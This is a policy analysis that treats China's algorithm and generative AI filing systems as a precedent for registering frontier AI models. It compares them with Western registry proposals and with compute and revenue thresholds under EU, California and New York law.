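# China's algorithm registry as a precedent for registering frontier AI models

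## How China's two filing systems work

China's algorithm registry is an official record of the algorithms that shape what people read, watch and buy online. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, opened it in 2022, and companies file documents about their own systems. In 2023 the CAC added a second filing for chatbots, image generators and other generative AI services, in which officials or their contractors also test the model before the public may use it. By the end of October 2026, 1,245 services had completed this second filing, according to the CAC's notice of 20 November, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

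Lawmakers elsewhere have since taken up registration for the most capable AI models. New York's RAISE Act requires large frontier developers to register from 1 January 2027. China has more than four years of experience with its filing systems, which makes them the obvious precedent, though the CAC built them for another purpose.

A registry is an official record of developers, models, training runs or computing facilities, which an authority builds from filings that the law requires. Registration, or filing, means giving the authority the required information, and does not by itself require approval. A licence is permission that an authority must grant before an activity can begin, and the authority can refuse it.

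A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. Developers produce one in a training run, a long computing job that feeds the model data and adjusts its internal numbers to improve its outputs. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in this run, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), and laws usually identify frontier models by that number. Such laws respond to concerns about dangerous capabilities, which are abilities that could contribute to mass harm, such as serious help with biological weapons or autonomous cyberattacks. None of these four terms appears in the Chinese regulations that created the filings.

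### Three regulations and one filing duty

The first regulation had little to do with AI as such and does not contain the words "artificial intelligence". Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, traces it to the news app Toutiao, whose algorithm chose stories for each reader and so weakened the Communist Party's control over which stories people saw. The CAC and three other agencies signed the regulation in December 2021, and it took effect on 1 March 2022.

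Article 24 of the *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (translated by Toner, Creemers and Webster, 2022) requires providers to file if their services have "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities". Lawyers read this test (the public-opinion trigger) broadly, and it recurs in every later rule. A provider that meets the test has 10 working days from the start of the service to submit its name, the service's form and field of application, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the text it proposes to make public. It must report changes within 10 working days and cancel the filing within 20 working days if the service ends.

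Officials then have 30 working days to respond. Under Article 25, they must issue a filing number and publish the entry if the papers are complete. Incomplete papers are the only ground for refusal the article gives. The provider must show the number on its website or app. If it fails to file and then refuses to correct this, or if the case is serious, it risks a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan and a temporary order to stop updating its content. On paper, providers only have to register, and they do so after launch.

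Article 27 separately requires the same providers to conduct a security assessment "according to relevant State regulations", but it does not specify which regulations.

The CAC published its first thirty registry entries in August 2022. *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* (Sheehan and Du, 2022) reports that they included algorithms from Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance.

By then a second regulation was already in draft. It covered "deep synthesis", the Chinese term for using deep learning to generate or alter text, images, sound and video, which is roughly what people now call generative AI. AGORA's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), an English text from an archive of AI laws, closely follows the earlier model. Article 19 imposes the filing duty under the same trigger, and Article 20 requires a security assessment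 for new products or functions that meet it. In a fuller translation from CYRILLA, a database of digital-rights law, Article 19 explicitly refers providers to the procedures of the earlier 2022 rules.

The deep-synthesis rules, which took effect on 10 January 2023, extended the filing duty to "technical supporters", the firms that supply the technology to service operators. Article 13 also introduced a requirement for app stores to check an app's filing and security assessment, and to reject or remove apps that broke the rules. App stores began checking filings before they listed AI apps, according to Mondaq's *Deciphering the AIGC Compliance Blueprint*, so a company that didn't file risked both a modest fine and losing access to users through app stores.

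The third regulation, the Interim Measures on generative AI, took effect on 15 August 2023. The CAC's draft would have required every provider to apply to the CAC for a security assessment before offering generative AI to the public (Library of Congress, 2023). The final Article 17 limits the duty to services that meet the public-opinion trigger, which must undergo a security assessment "in accordance with relevant state provisions" and file their algorithms under the 2022 rules. Article 2 excludes companies and research institutions that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in mainland China (AGORA, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, 2023).

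Someone who had only these three texts would conclude that China has one registry, which it extended twice.

### The filing that the rules do not name

In practice, the CAC kept the 2022 algorithm filing and added a second filing for public generative AI products. The best account in English is *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, who read the Chinese legal commentary and interviewed lawyers who had taken AI companies through the process between April and June 2024. Those lawyers spoke of a "dual registration system". They described the algorithm filing as relatively easy and largely a formality. The second filing was much harder to complete, and the authorities tested the model directly over several rounds.

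No article of the Interim Measures sets out this second procedure. Its most likely legal basis is the undefined "security assessment" in Article 17. In the summer of 2023, some lawyers called the procedure "security assessment 2.0" because the state had at first relied on a 2018 assessment for new technologies, which also involved the police. After the final measures came out, lawyers switched to the name "generative AI large model filing", and the CAC was the only agency in charge of the procedure. The only official sign of a separate system that Bit Wise found was that results for generative AI appeared through provincial offices and in a compiled list instead of on the algorithm registry's website.

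The CAC is now more open about the second filing. Its notices use the term "generative AI service filing" and cite the Interim Measures as the basis, although the text of the measures has not changed to match. The steps are still known mainly from practitioners, and Bit Wise's informants contradicted each other on several of them. They also warned that what happened to one company might not happen to the next. Specialists disagree about whether the second filing amounts to a licence.

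For a company that wants to launch a chatbot in China, the route looks roughly like this:

1. The company works out whether the public-opinion trigger applies. For a chatbot open to the public the answer is yes, and officials have reportedly applied the trigger to some products for business customers too.
2. It makes the algorithm filing online, with a self-assessment and a short description for publication, and receives a number if the papers are complete.
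3. It starts the generative AI filing with the cyberspace office of its province. (Some of Bit Wise's sources said that the company applies, others that it waits for the CAC to ask.) It hands over a security self-assessment, its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
4. It opens test accounts for the officials, who try the model out. If they dislike the answers, the company adjusts the model and they test again.
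5. Once the officials are content, the provincial office announces the filing and the CAC adds the service to its national list. The company launches, and displays the model's name and filing number in the product.
6. After launch it reports changes, and stays in contact with the regulator much as an ordinary content platform does.

Article 24 lets a company complete step 2 up to 10 days after launch, but this is little help to a company with a chatbot, which must complete steps 3 to 5 before releasing the chatbot to the public.

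Another firm that builds an app on the finished chatbot follows a shorter process. If the app calls a model that already has a filing, through a programming interface or similar means, the firm only has to register with the local office. The CAC calls this registration (*dengji*), as distinct from filing (*beian*). The November 2026 notice lists 955 local registrations in addition to the 1,245 filings.

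### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The two-track structure remains in place. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a law-firm overview from April, still lists the 2022 and 2023 rules among those companies must follow. *Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a guide for international lawyers, describes "dual filing" as the current requirement: companies file both older and generative kinds of algorithms with the central CAC, and also file generative AI services with the provincial office.

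The number of filings and registrations has changed most. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports 748 completed filings and 435 local registrations at the end of 2025, including 446 filings and 330 registrations from that year. Comparing these totals with the November notice shows that companies added another 497 filings and 520 local registrations in the first ten months of 2026, so local registration, the lighter track, is now growing faster than filing.

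That probably suits the regulator. One lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024 that the CAC was struggling with the number of filings and was thinking of reserving the thorough procedure for high-risk models. Local registration also reduces the CAC's workload, but it sorts apps by whether the underlying model already has a filing rather than by how risky the app is. Beijing's officials say they have cut the average filing time to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026).

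The second system now covers new kinds of product. 植德律师事务所's *人工智能月刊* (2026), a law firm's monthly digest, reports that in July 2026 the CAC announced filings for seven generative AI services that run on mobile phones, and that separate measures on AI that imitates human companionship came into force the same month. The September and October batch included three more phone services and one companion service.

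Apple is the best-known company to go through the process recently. It received clearance for Apple Intelligence on iPhones in July 2026, and Shanghai's regulator announced a registration for tablets and laptops in November, according to *Apple Intelligence AI service registers with Chinese regulator for use on tablets* (2026).

Enforcement has also increased. A national CAC campaign in 2025 began with a phase that targeted AI products without a filing, among other things. Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, a review of that year, finds that local penalties were mainly for unsafe content and missing filings or registrations. The older algorithm filing system also remains in use. In April 2026 the central offices of the party and the government told platforms to observe algorithm filing strictly, in a document on the treatment of delivery riders and similar workers (summarised in 星島頭條's *內地促加強互聯網平台算法治理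 保障新就業群體權益*, 2026).

Bigger legal changes are pending. On 3 July 2026 the CAC published a draft revision of China's 2000 general rules for internet services. 金羊网's *涉网络AI、未成年人保护等 新管理办法草案征求意见* (2026) reports that the draft would require a security assessment of any internet service that meets the public-opinion trigger. The general rules are an administrative regulation and outrank the departmental rules of 2022 and 2023, so the revision would give the assessment duty a firmer legal basis. The government had not adopted the draft by late August, according to 聯合新聞網's *大陸修網路信息管理辦法 言論、帳號、AI全面納管*. The legislature's work plans for 2025 and 2026 include a national AI law, but Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* notes that no official draft is public. Legislators added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, but it sets no detailed duties for companies.

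### Four things a registry can record

Anyone who designs a registry has to decide what one entry stands for. There are four main candidates, and China's systems cover them unevenly.

| Object | What an entry would identify | China's two systems |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | The company that trains a model | In part: companies file as providers of a service or as technical supporters |
| Models | A particular trained model | In part: a filing ties a service to a named model |
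| Training runs | One training job, with its dates and training compute | No |
| Computing facilities | The data centres and chips that could carry out such a job | No |

Both answers are partial because each filing in the two Chinese systems covers a service rather than a model. Baidu's ERNIE model has one algorithm filing for the consumer app and another for the products Baidu sells to businesses, and Apple had to register again to offer the same assistant on another class of device. ABC Color rightly cautions in *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados en el país* (2026) that the CAC's totals do not equal the number of models or companies in China.

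The online form for the algorithm filing includes a field for the names and sources of training data sets, as Sheehan and Du found in the user manual. But the filing articles of the three regulations do not require companies to report when a training run took place, how much compute it used or where the chips were located. Under Article 2 of the Interim Measures, a company could train the most capable model in China and use it only internally without having to file in either system.

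## Deciding what the registry is for

In July 2023 an American company could sell a powerful AI model worldwide without filing anything. Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) started from that fact in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*. They argued that governments knew only what companies chose to disclose about generative models, and that even the companies could only guess at what their rivals had. They concluded that a country should begin by finding out who was training the largest models and whether anyone's use of them might break existing laws, such as export controls.

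Hadfield and colleagues pointed to existing registration requirements for corporations, securities brokers, firms that handle civilian nuclear material and laboratories that keep dangerous pathogens. They expected that most of those who complied would mean no harm, so a developer that avoided such a light duty would stand out as needing closer scrutiny. That only works if the authority has some other way to notice who has not registered. They proposed making it illegal to use an unregistered model so that customers would help enforce the rule, but this does nothing about a developer that has no customers.

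They also argued on democratic grounds that decisions about how fast a model spreads and which tests it needs affect everyone, so executives who answer to shareholders should not be the only people with the facts.

Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, restates the case using the scholar James Scott's term "legibility", which means a state's ability to see and record what it governs. States have long used land maps and compulsory surnames for this purpose. Frontier models are unusually hard for a state to understand. A regulator who wants to understand a car or a medical device can buy one, take it apart and test it, with public science and often a published patent to help. But academic researchers cannot afford to build their own frontier model, the companies keep their methods secret, and nobody can reliably predict from a model's design what it will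 be able to do.

This argument does not depend on how dangerous one thinks AI is. Hadfield points to Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who believe that AI could threaten humanity's existence, and to Yann LeCun, who finds the idea ridiculous. The three shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on machine learning, and a government has no good way to choose between them. A registry would collect facts relevant to their dispute.

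She and her co-authors set the threshold for registration just above GPT-4, the largest model of its day, because the state had no knowledge of models beyond that point. They were not trying to identify where risk begins, so an official who treated a missing entry as proof of safety would be misusing the registry.

### Registration without a licence

McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, worked the idea up into a detailed design, with Hadfield as one of the four authors. They want a registry to let a government do four things:

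- follow what frontier models can do and what risks they carry, and forecast where the technology is heading;
- find the models to which a rule applies, and the company responsible for each, when it enforces that rule;
- write new rules for particular classes of model, on the basis of evidence;
- train civil servants who understand the technology, and give different agencies a common vocabulary.

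These aims require very different entries. Finding the responsible company takes little more than a name and an address. Corporate registration already works this way, and claimants use it to find out where to deliver court papers. Monitoring capabilities and risks takes far more information, which must also be accurate.

McKernon and colleagues nevertheless insist on a minimal registry. The form should omit any question that serves none of the stated aims, and registration should involve no licence and no mandatory standards. They argue that licensing suits mature industries, where regulators understand the risks and know which precautions work. In 2024, they judged that neither the tests of AI models nor the standards for securing them were mature enough, so a licensing authority would have forced developers to adopt practices whose effects nobody understood well. Hadfield takes the same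 position two years later, proposing a registry that would require disclosure but no particular test or minimum standard.

In the 2024 design, the authors assure readers that the registry is not a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation. Shortly afterward, they write that a registry could enable licensing systems, mandatory off-switches, audits of particular laboratories, and limits on who may use the strongest models. The two passages are compatible, because the authors would add such rules only if evidence showed a need. But a developer who reads both will expect more rules to follow, and a government that wants cooperation would do better to admit at the start that they might.

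### What lawmakers proposed in 2026

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to notify the federal government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm. President Trump repealed the order in January 2025. A 2024 bill in Congress would have set up an AI safety review office to oversee frontier models, chips and cloud computing. Hadfield wrote that the country still had no registration regime specific to AI. New York's RAISE Act will soon create one in that state.

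At the federal level, the nearest equivalent is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Trahan's office, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would receive registrations and incident reports, and would license private organisations to assess developers. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises the bill for creating this office in a single line of its definitions, and notes that the new officer would have 180 days to set up all the required regulations and mechanisms. The original bill would also have stopped states from placing certain new duties on AI developers. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Trahan outlined a revision in November under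 which more protective state laws would survive.

Senators have discussed both weaker and stronger measures. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) describes a proposal to require disclosures from certain AI companies, with enforcement by the Federal Trade Commission. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Reuters, 2026) reports that negotiators in separate talks considered giving the commerce secretary power to demand proof that developers take reasonable precautions and to send government auditors to test the products. President Trump suggested that he would not sign new rules.

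A draft from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office in the U.S. Congress contains a public registry, but it is for foreign AI developers and is part of a title on liability for harm. The registry is presumably meant to give American claimants someone to sue.

On 4 December AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported no clear consensus on the core ideas for federal law. The leading proposals it lists are safety standards, continuous independent evaluation, mandatory incident reports and transparency rules, but not registration. The sponsors of these bills mostly want audits and enforceable duties, and where they include registration at all, it serves as a list of whom to contact. That purpose is reasonable but far smaller than Hadfield's, whose registry would be the government's main way to learn about the technology.

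The developers have asked for supervision in general terms. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic called in September for slower development of AI capabilities, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI agreed. Later that month Amodei, Altman, Musk and three other chief executives signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that relies on internal and external auditors. AP notes that nobody knows how much oversight the companies would accept. Still, companies that have promised to let auditors in would have a weak case for calling a registry entry intrusive.

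### China's different aim

The CAC built its filings to control what the public sees. The research group Convergence Analysis, which published the McKernon design, described China's registry in a 2024 review of AI regulation as first and foremost a tool for aligning algorithms with the Communist Party's political and social agenda. The group sees the kinds of systems a government wants registered as a clear sign of its priorities. China's registry covers services that recommend or generate content for the public. The European Union's covers AI in uses that could damage people's rights, such as education. The Biden order covered models above a compute threshold, whatever their use.

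China's rules require a company to register even a modest algorithm that picks headlines for a popular news app. They might well not require it to register a large model that is very good at virology if it offers the model only to a few hundred laboratories. Hadfield and McKernon would register the virology model but not the news algorithm.

The aims overlap somewhat. McKernon and colleagues include mass disinformation among the risks that justify a registry, and officials everywhere want to know which company to call when something goes wrong.

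Because of this difference, the main objection to China as a precedent is that a registry built for one aim provides little information for another. A biosecurity official cannot learn from China's list of generative AI filings which of the underlying models, if any, could help someone make a pathogen. Western designs have the same weakness, since a registry of very large training runs would miss a small model that specialises in biology. To address this, McKernon and colleagues proposed a threshold a thousand times lower for models whose training data comes mainly from high-risk fields.

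Advocates reply that basic records are the first step toward better requirements, because officials learn from them which developers exist and which questions are worth asking. The *AI Incident Reporting Act*, a bill pending in the U.S. Congress, would for example have officials set "capability or other thresholds" to decide which models pose significant risks to national security or public safety. Those thresholds would be hard to set well without a record of which models exist and what their developers know about them.

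China's history only partly supports this reply. The CAC moved from paperwork in 2022 to tests of the model in 2023. But Chinese lawyers traced the tests to a security assessment from 2018, so the tests may have had little to do with what the CAC learned from its registry. The tests also had the same aim as the paperwork, which was to keep content acceptable, so they are not evidence that a content registry will in time become a safety registry. Still, the developers' suspicion that a light filing will lead to heavier requirements seems reasonable, since the CAC added the more demanding tests within about a year and a half of introducing the filing.

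The reply is sound for a registry that asks about the right things from the start, even if it asks only a little.

### Five questions for any registry

A government worried about dangerous capabilities needs a registry to record who is developing a model, how large it is, what it can do, how the developer safeguards it, and what has changed since the filing.

The answers are least trustworthy when the developer gives no evidence and the registry simply stores its statement. The developer can also supply evidence that an official can check, such as test results or a report by an outside assessor. The government can go further and send its own staff or contractors to look. America's Federal Select Agent Program, which covers dangerous pathogens and toxins, does this. Laboratories declare what they hold, who has access and how they secure it, and inspectors then confirm this.

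A minimal registry on the lines of the 2023 and 2024 proposals would do much less:

| Question | Answer in a minimal registry | What would strengthen it |
|---|---|---|
| Who is developing the model? | Statement with evidence: officials can look up the company's name and number | Records from data centres of who uses their computing power |
| How large is it? | Bare statement | Records of the hardware and the dates of the training run |
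| What can it do? | Statement with evidence that the developer selects | Tests by government auditors |
| How does the developer safeguard it? | Bare statement | An outside assessor's report, or an inspection |
| What has changed since the filing? | Bare statement, renewed twice a year | Repeated tests, and proof that the model is still the same one |

The easiest answer to check is who is developing a model, but only for developers who file. The Western proposals would require developers to register a model before deploying it to the public, so a model used only in-house could go unregistered.

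**How large it is.** A model's size can be measured by its training compute, the amount of its training data, or its number of parameters, which are the internal numbers that training adjusts. A developer could misstate any of these, but an official who knew the hardware and the dates of a training run could work out the most compute it could have used. The Biden order, for example, covered training runs above 10²⁶ operations and computing clusters that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster at exactly that limit, running at its full theoretical speed, would need a million seconds, or about twelve days, to reach the training threshold. This kind of calculation would expose an exaggerated figure, but developers who want to avoid a threshold have more reason to understate. To catch that, the official would also need to know what the cluster was doing throughout that period.

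Even a correct figure for a model's size is a poor guide to its ability, and it becomes less reliable over time. McKernon and colleagues point out that training methods improve, so a model from 2030 could be far more capable than a 2027 model of the same size.

The best evidence of what a model can do comes from capability evaluations, tests in which the tester tries to bring out the model's full ability. The Western designs ask developers to report the evaluations they have run. But Hadfield would not require any particular one, so a developer that never tested its model for cyberattacks could truthfully leave that part of the form empty. McKernon and colleagues considered the evaluations of 2024 too weak even to decide which models belonged on the registry, so they used size instead. China's officials do observe models directly, through test accounts that companies open for them, but they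 mainly look for forbidden content, and a model that avoids it may still be able to carry out cyberattacks.

**How the developer safeguards the model.** A minimal registry would hold the developer's own description of its security and of how it monitors the model after release. The U.S. Congress' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would also require a licensed organisation to review whether very large developers' risk frameworks, governance and monitoring are adequate. This third-party evidence would be worth much more than a self-assessment, although no official would have seen the safeguards at work.

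**What has changed.** Developers alter their models constantly, so deciding which changes to register may be the hardest question. McKernon and colleagues would have developers confirm or update each entry twice a year, because they thought the quarterly reports that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 would put constant pressure on laboratories for little extra safety information. They would group similar models into families. A new version would need a full entry if it exceeded the family's best by some margin, say 20 per cent, in parameters, compute or data. Otherwise, the developer would usually have to register only its name. A version that gained a dangerous skill from a little extra training could therefore avoid a full entry. To address this, McKernon and colleagues add a trigger for large jumps in dangerous capabilities, but they concede that reliable tests for such jumps did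 not yet exist.

Government tests do not solve this problem. An auditor who uses a company's model over the internet, as a customer would, cannot easily tell whether the developer has modified it since the last test, or even which of several models answered a question. Hadfield gives this as one reason evaluators need access to the models themselves and to how companies build them. Without that access, a test result describes the system that answered on the day of the test, which may not be the one the registry entry now refers to.

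## Choosing who must register: public influence, compute or revenue

A registration law needs a test for which developers must register. China's test is whether a service can influence the public, the European Union's is how much computing went into the model, and New York's combines computing with the developer's revenue.

New York took its test from California's SB 53, a 2025 law that requires safety reports from frontier developers but not registration. California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the review must consider whether developers can tell before training if the law covers them, whether the test is simple, and whether people outside the company can verify the answer. These are useful criteria for a trigger, but a registry for dangerous capabilities must also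 catch the models that have them, which the simple tests have trouble doing.

### What the public-opinion trigger catches

China's trigger does well on California's list. A company knows in advance whether it means to open a chatbot to the public, and an official can check by looking in an app store. According to Bit Wise, the trigger generally covers any chatbot or image generator open to the public, whether people use it through a chat window or a programming interface. Even a weak model needs a filing if the public in mainland China can use it.

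The trigger can miss a very capable model that the public cannot reach. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* describes a recent American case in which Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos to selected partners because it feared misuse for cybercrime. People without security training had reportedly used the model to find software flaws and build working attacks. A Chinese company that released a model this way could argue that it had not offered the model to the public. Officials might reject that argument if the model served business customers, but a model for internal use is exempt. Developers have more reason to restrict access to models they consider more dangerous, which makes those models less likely to appear in the registry.

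A rough estimate suggests that many models were missing from the Chinese list in 2024. Bit Wise reports that the technology outlet 36kr counted 305 models in China in May of that year, of which about 45% had registered, leaving roughly 168 without a filing. Academic research institutions had developed 60 of the 305, and they may not have needed to file because they may never have intended to put their models online. If none of those 60 had registered, about 56% of the remaining 245 had, and 108 still lacked a filing. Some of their developers may have been waiting for approval, and others may have sold only to businesses. The CAC publishes only successful filings, so outsiders cannot tell these cases from evasion, and the estimate is poor evidence that developers had broken any rule.

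A registration trigger also changes what companies do. Bit Wise expected some to concentrate on business customers, or to launch abroad first while waiting for a result in China. A compute threshold instead tempts companies to stop training just below it.

### The thresholds in Europe and America

The EU's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission of the largest frontier models, though it has no registry of them as such. As of July 2026, according to the Commission's *Article 51* page, the law classifies a general-purpose model as having "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities. It presumes a model has them if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP.

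In guidelines for developers, the European Commission (2025) sets a lower threshold for general-purpose models, at 10²³ FLOP of training compute for models that can generate language or turn text into images or video. The threshold is only indicative. A model trained with less compute still counts as general-purpose if it handles many different tasks well, and a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP to transcribe speech does not count if it can do little else.

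California and New York set a firmer threshold, at ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the final text of the RAISE Act, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an earlier version in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would make it more specific, and the amendments that followed copied California's definitions, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*.

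The New York registration duty applies to large developers that develop, deploy or operate a frontier model wholly or partly in the state. Unlike China's trigger, it can cover a model with no customers. But a model that a company builds and runs entirely in California for its own staff seems to fall outside the act. New York also exempts Empire AI, a research computing consortium, and academic research at the state's accredited universities. Some research models can therefore go unregistered, as in China, though few universities could afford 10²⁶ operations.

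Only a handful of companies are likely to register. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that five to eight fall under SB 53, which uses the same tests. It also states that no current model meets the 10²⁶ threshold, which it puts several orders of magnitude above current training runs. These claims are hard to reconcile, because the law covers only companies that have trained such a model or started to. The claimed gap is also hard to reconcile with Meta's Llama 3 405B, from 2024. Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* reports that Austria's regulator puts that model's training compute at about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is below the American threshold by a factor of less than three.

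### Calculating a model's compute

For most language models, a developer or an official can estimate training compute from two numbers:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, the word fragments that the model reads. The factor of six is there because, for each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, P should count only those active parameters.

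Take a model with 200 billion active parameters and 30 trillion training tokens:

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The developer would have to notify the European Commission, but the model would not count as a frontier model in California or New York. Suppose the developer then applies reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's successful attempts at tasks, and this stage takes another 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Both states count reinforcement learning and fine-tuning along with the original run, so the total is 1.08 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the model crosses their threshold too. An official who applied the formula only to the original run would miss two thirds of the compute.

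The formula also shows why the number of parameters is a poor substitute for compute. One of the Commission's examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, took 7.5 × 10²² FLOP to train, which is under the Commission's lower threshold. Another has only 600 million parameters, but its developer used about eleven times as many tokens, so training took 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, which is over the threshold.

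McKernon and colleagues proposed requiring registration for any model that meets at least one of several thresholds, including 10²⁶ FLOP, 10¹⁴ training tokens and 10¹² active parameters. A model with 100 billion active parameters and slightly more than 10¹⁴ training tokens would need only about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so it would meet the data threshold but not the compute threshold. They took their lower threshold for high-risk fields, 10²³ FLOP, from President Biden's executive order, which applied it to models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

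The Commission allows a second method, for developers who would rather count hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H each chip's peak speed and U the share of that speed that the job achieves. Whichever method a developer chooses, the Commission accepts an estimate the developer believes is accurate within 30%. If the model in the example is reported at 1.08 × 10²⁶, the true figure could be anywhere from about 7.6 × 10²⁵ to 1.4 × 10²⁶, a range that includes the American threshold. The National Law Review advises companies to write a memorandum recording their computing assumptions. A registry could usefully require one from any developer within, say, 30% of the threshold, including those who conclude they are below it.

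The laws also differ on which computing counts toward a model's total. The EU guidelines include the computing used to generate private synthetic data, which is training material written by another model. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, it must count the computing for all 100. It may leave out safety tests, failed experiments and synthetic data that anyone can download. The American definitions do not mention synthetic data, so the same model could have different totals under EU and American rules.

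The rules also differ on companies that modify someone else's model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that in the EU, these companies take on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold is 1.2 × 10²⁵. The American text counts the compute used for the original run plus any changes that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". Read literally, this could make a company a frontier developer if it lightly fine-tunes another firm's frontier model. DWT's lawyers are confident that companies which merely host a model or build applications on it are not frontier developers, but the National Law Review says that fine-tuning requires "closer assessment". New York's financial regulator can make rules under the act and should settle this early.

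### How far compute still indicates capability

The Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do, but keeps the measure because developers can estimate it easily. The proxy has become worse because of more effective training after the main run, distillation, and general gains in efficiency.

The Chinese company DeepSeek's January 2025 report on its R1 model describes a gain in mathematical ability that an official tracking only total compute would barely have noticed. The base model had 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took an estimated 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. Reinforcement learning, which used little compute compared with the original run, then raised an experimental version's score on a mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71%. Mathematics is not a dangerous capability, though, and a competition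 score is a narrow measure.

Distillation means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. DeepSeek also distilled R1 into an existing model with 32 billion parameters, which then scored 72.6% on the same competition, compared with 79.8% for R1.

The accounting rules make distillation attractive to anyone who wants to stay under a threshold. Suppose the 200-billion-parameter model in the earlier example writes 10 trillion tokens of private training data for a student model with 20 billion parameters:

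- Training the student takes 6 × (2 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹³, or 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Generating the data takes about two operations per parameter of the larger model for each token, or 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.
- The compute that trained the larger model, 1.08 × 10²⁶ FLOP, does not count under the EU guidelines.

The student's official compute total is 5.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about half the EU threshold, even if it has acquired much of its teacher's virology capabilities. New York's legislature tried to address this problem in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in 2025, which covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million. The state dropped this clause when it adopted California's definitions. That was a mistake, at least for a registry, because a developer knows which model it used as a teacher and could report it in one line.

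Efficiency creates a more awkward problem for a fixed compute threshold. As chips improve and budgets grow, more ordinary models exceed it. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the EU's 10²⁵ threshold within months, and that experts and EU governments had urged an update. Meanwhile, better training methods allow models below the threshold to reach a given capability. Raising the threshold would shorten the Commission's list but miss more of these efficient models, while keeping it would leave staff spending their time on models that no longer stand out.

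The Commission can amend the threshold without new legislation. Its research arm published studies in October 2025 on compute thresholds, safety benchmarks and a model's reach as possible criteria, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025). The Commission made the compute review a priority in an internal note from early 2026, as LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports, but Bertuzzi found two months later that it had not committed to a change. The threshold was still 10²⁵ in July.

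### The revenue test

New York requires registration only from a "large frontier developer", a company that has passed the compute test and whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates' revenue counts toward the total, so a small laboratory that belongs to a large technology company is covered. Developers with less revenue must still publish a basic report on each new frontier model and report serious safety incidents. They do not have to register, publish a safety framework or submit summaries of internal-use risks to the state.

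A revenue test is easy to apply, and accountants can verify it. It also spares small firms, which California's legislature wanted to do. But a laboratory can train a frontier model on investors' money before it sells anything. An H100, a common AI chip, has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, so at 40% utilisation a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 70 million chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $140 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford.

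In SB 53, California's legislature found that smaller companies, or companies behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that further legislation may then be necessary. A registry would be a good way to notice when this happens, but New York's will not list those companies.

The following cases assume that each developer has no other model. "Public" includes users in mainland China, the EU and New York.

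| Model | China's public-opinion trigger | EU's 10²⁵ presumption | New York's registration duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak public chatbot, 10²² FLOP | Yes | No | No |
| Public model, 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, from a company with revenue of $10 billion | Yes | Yes | No |
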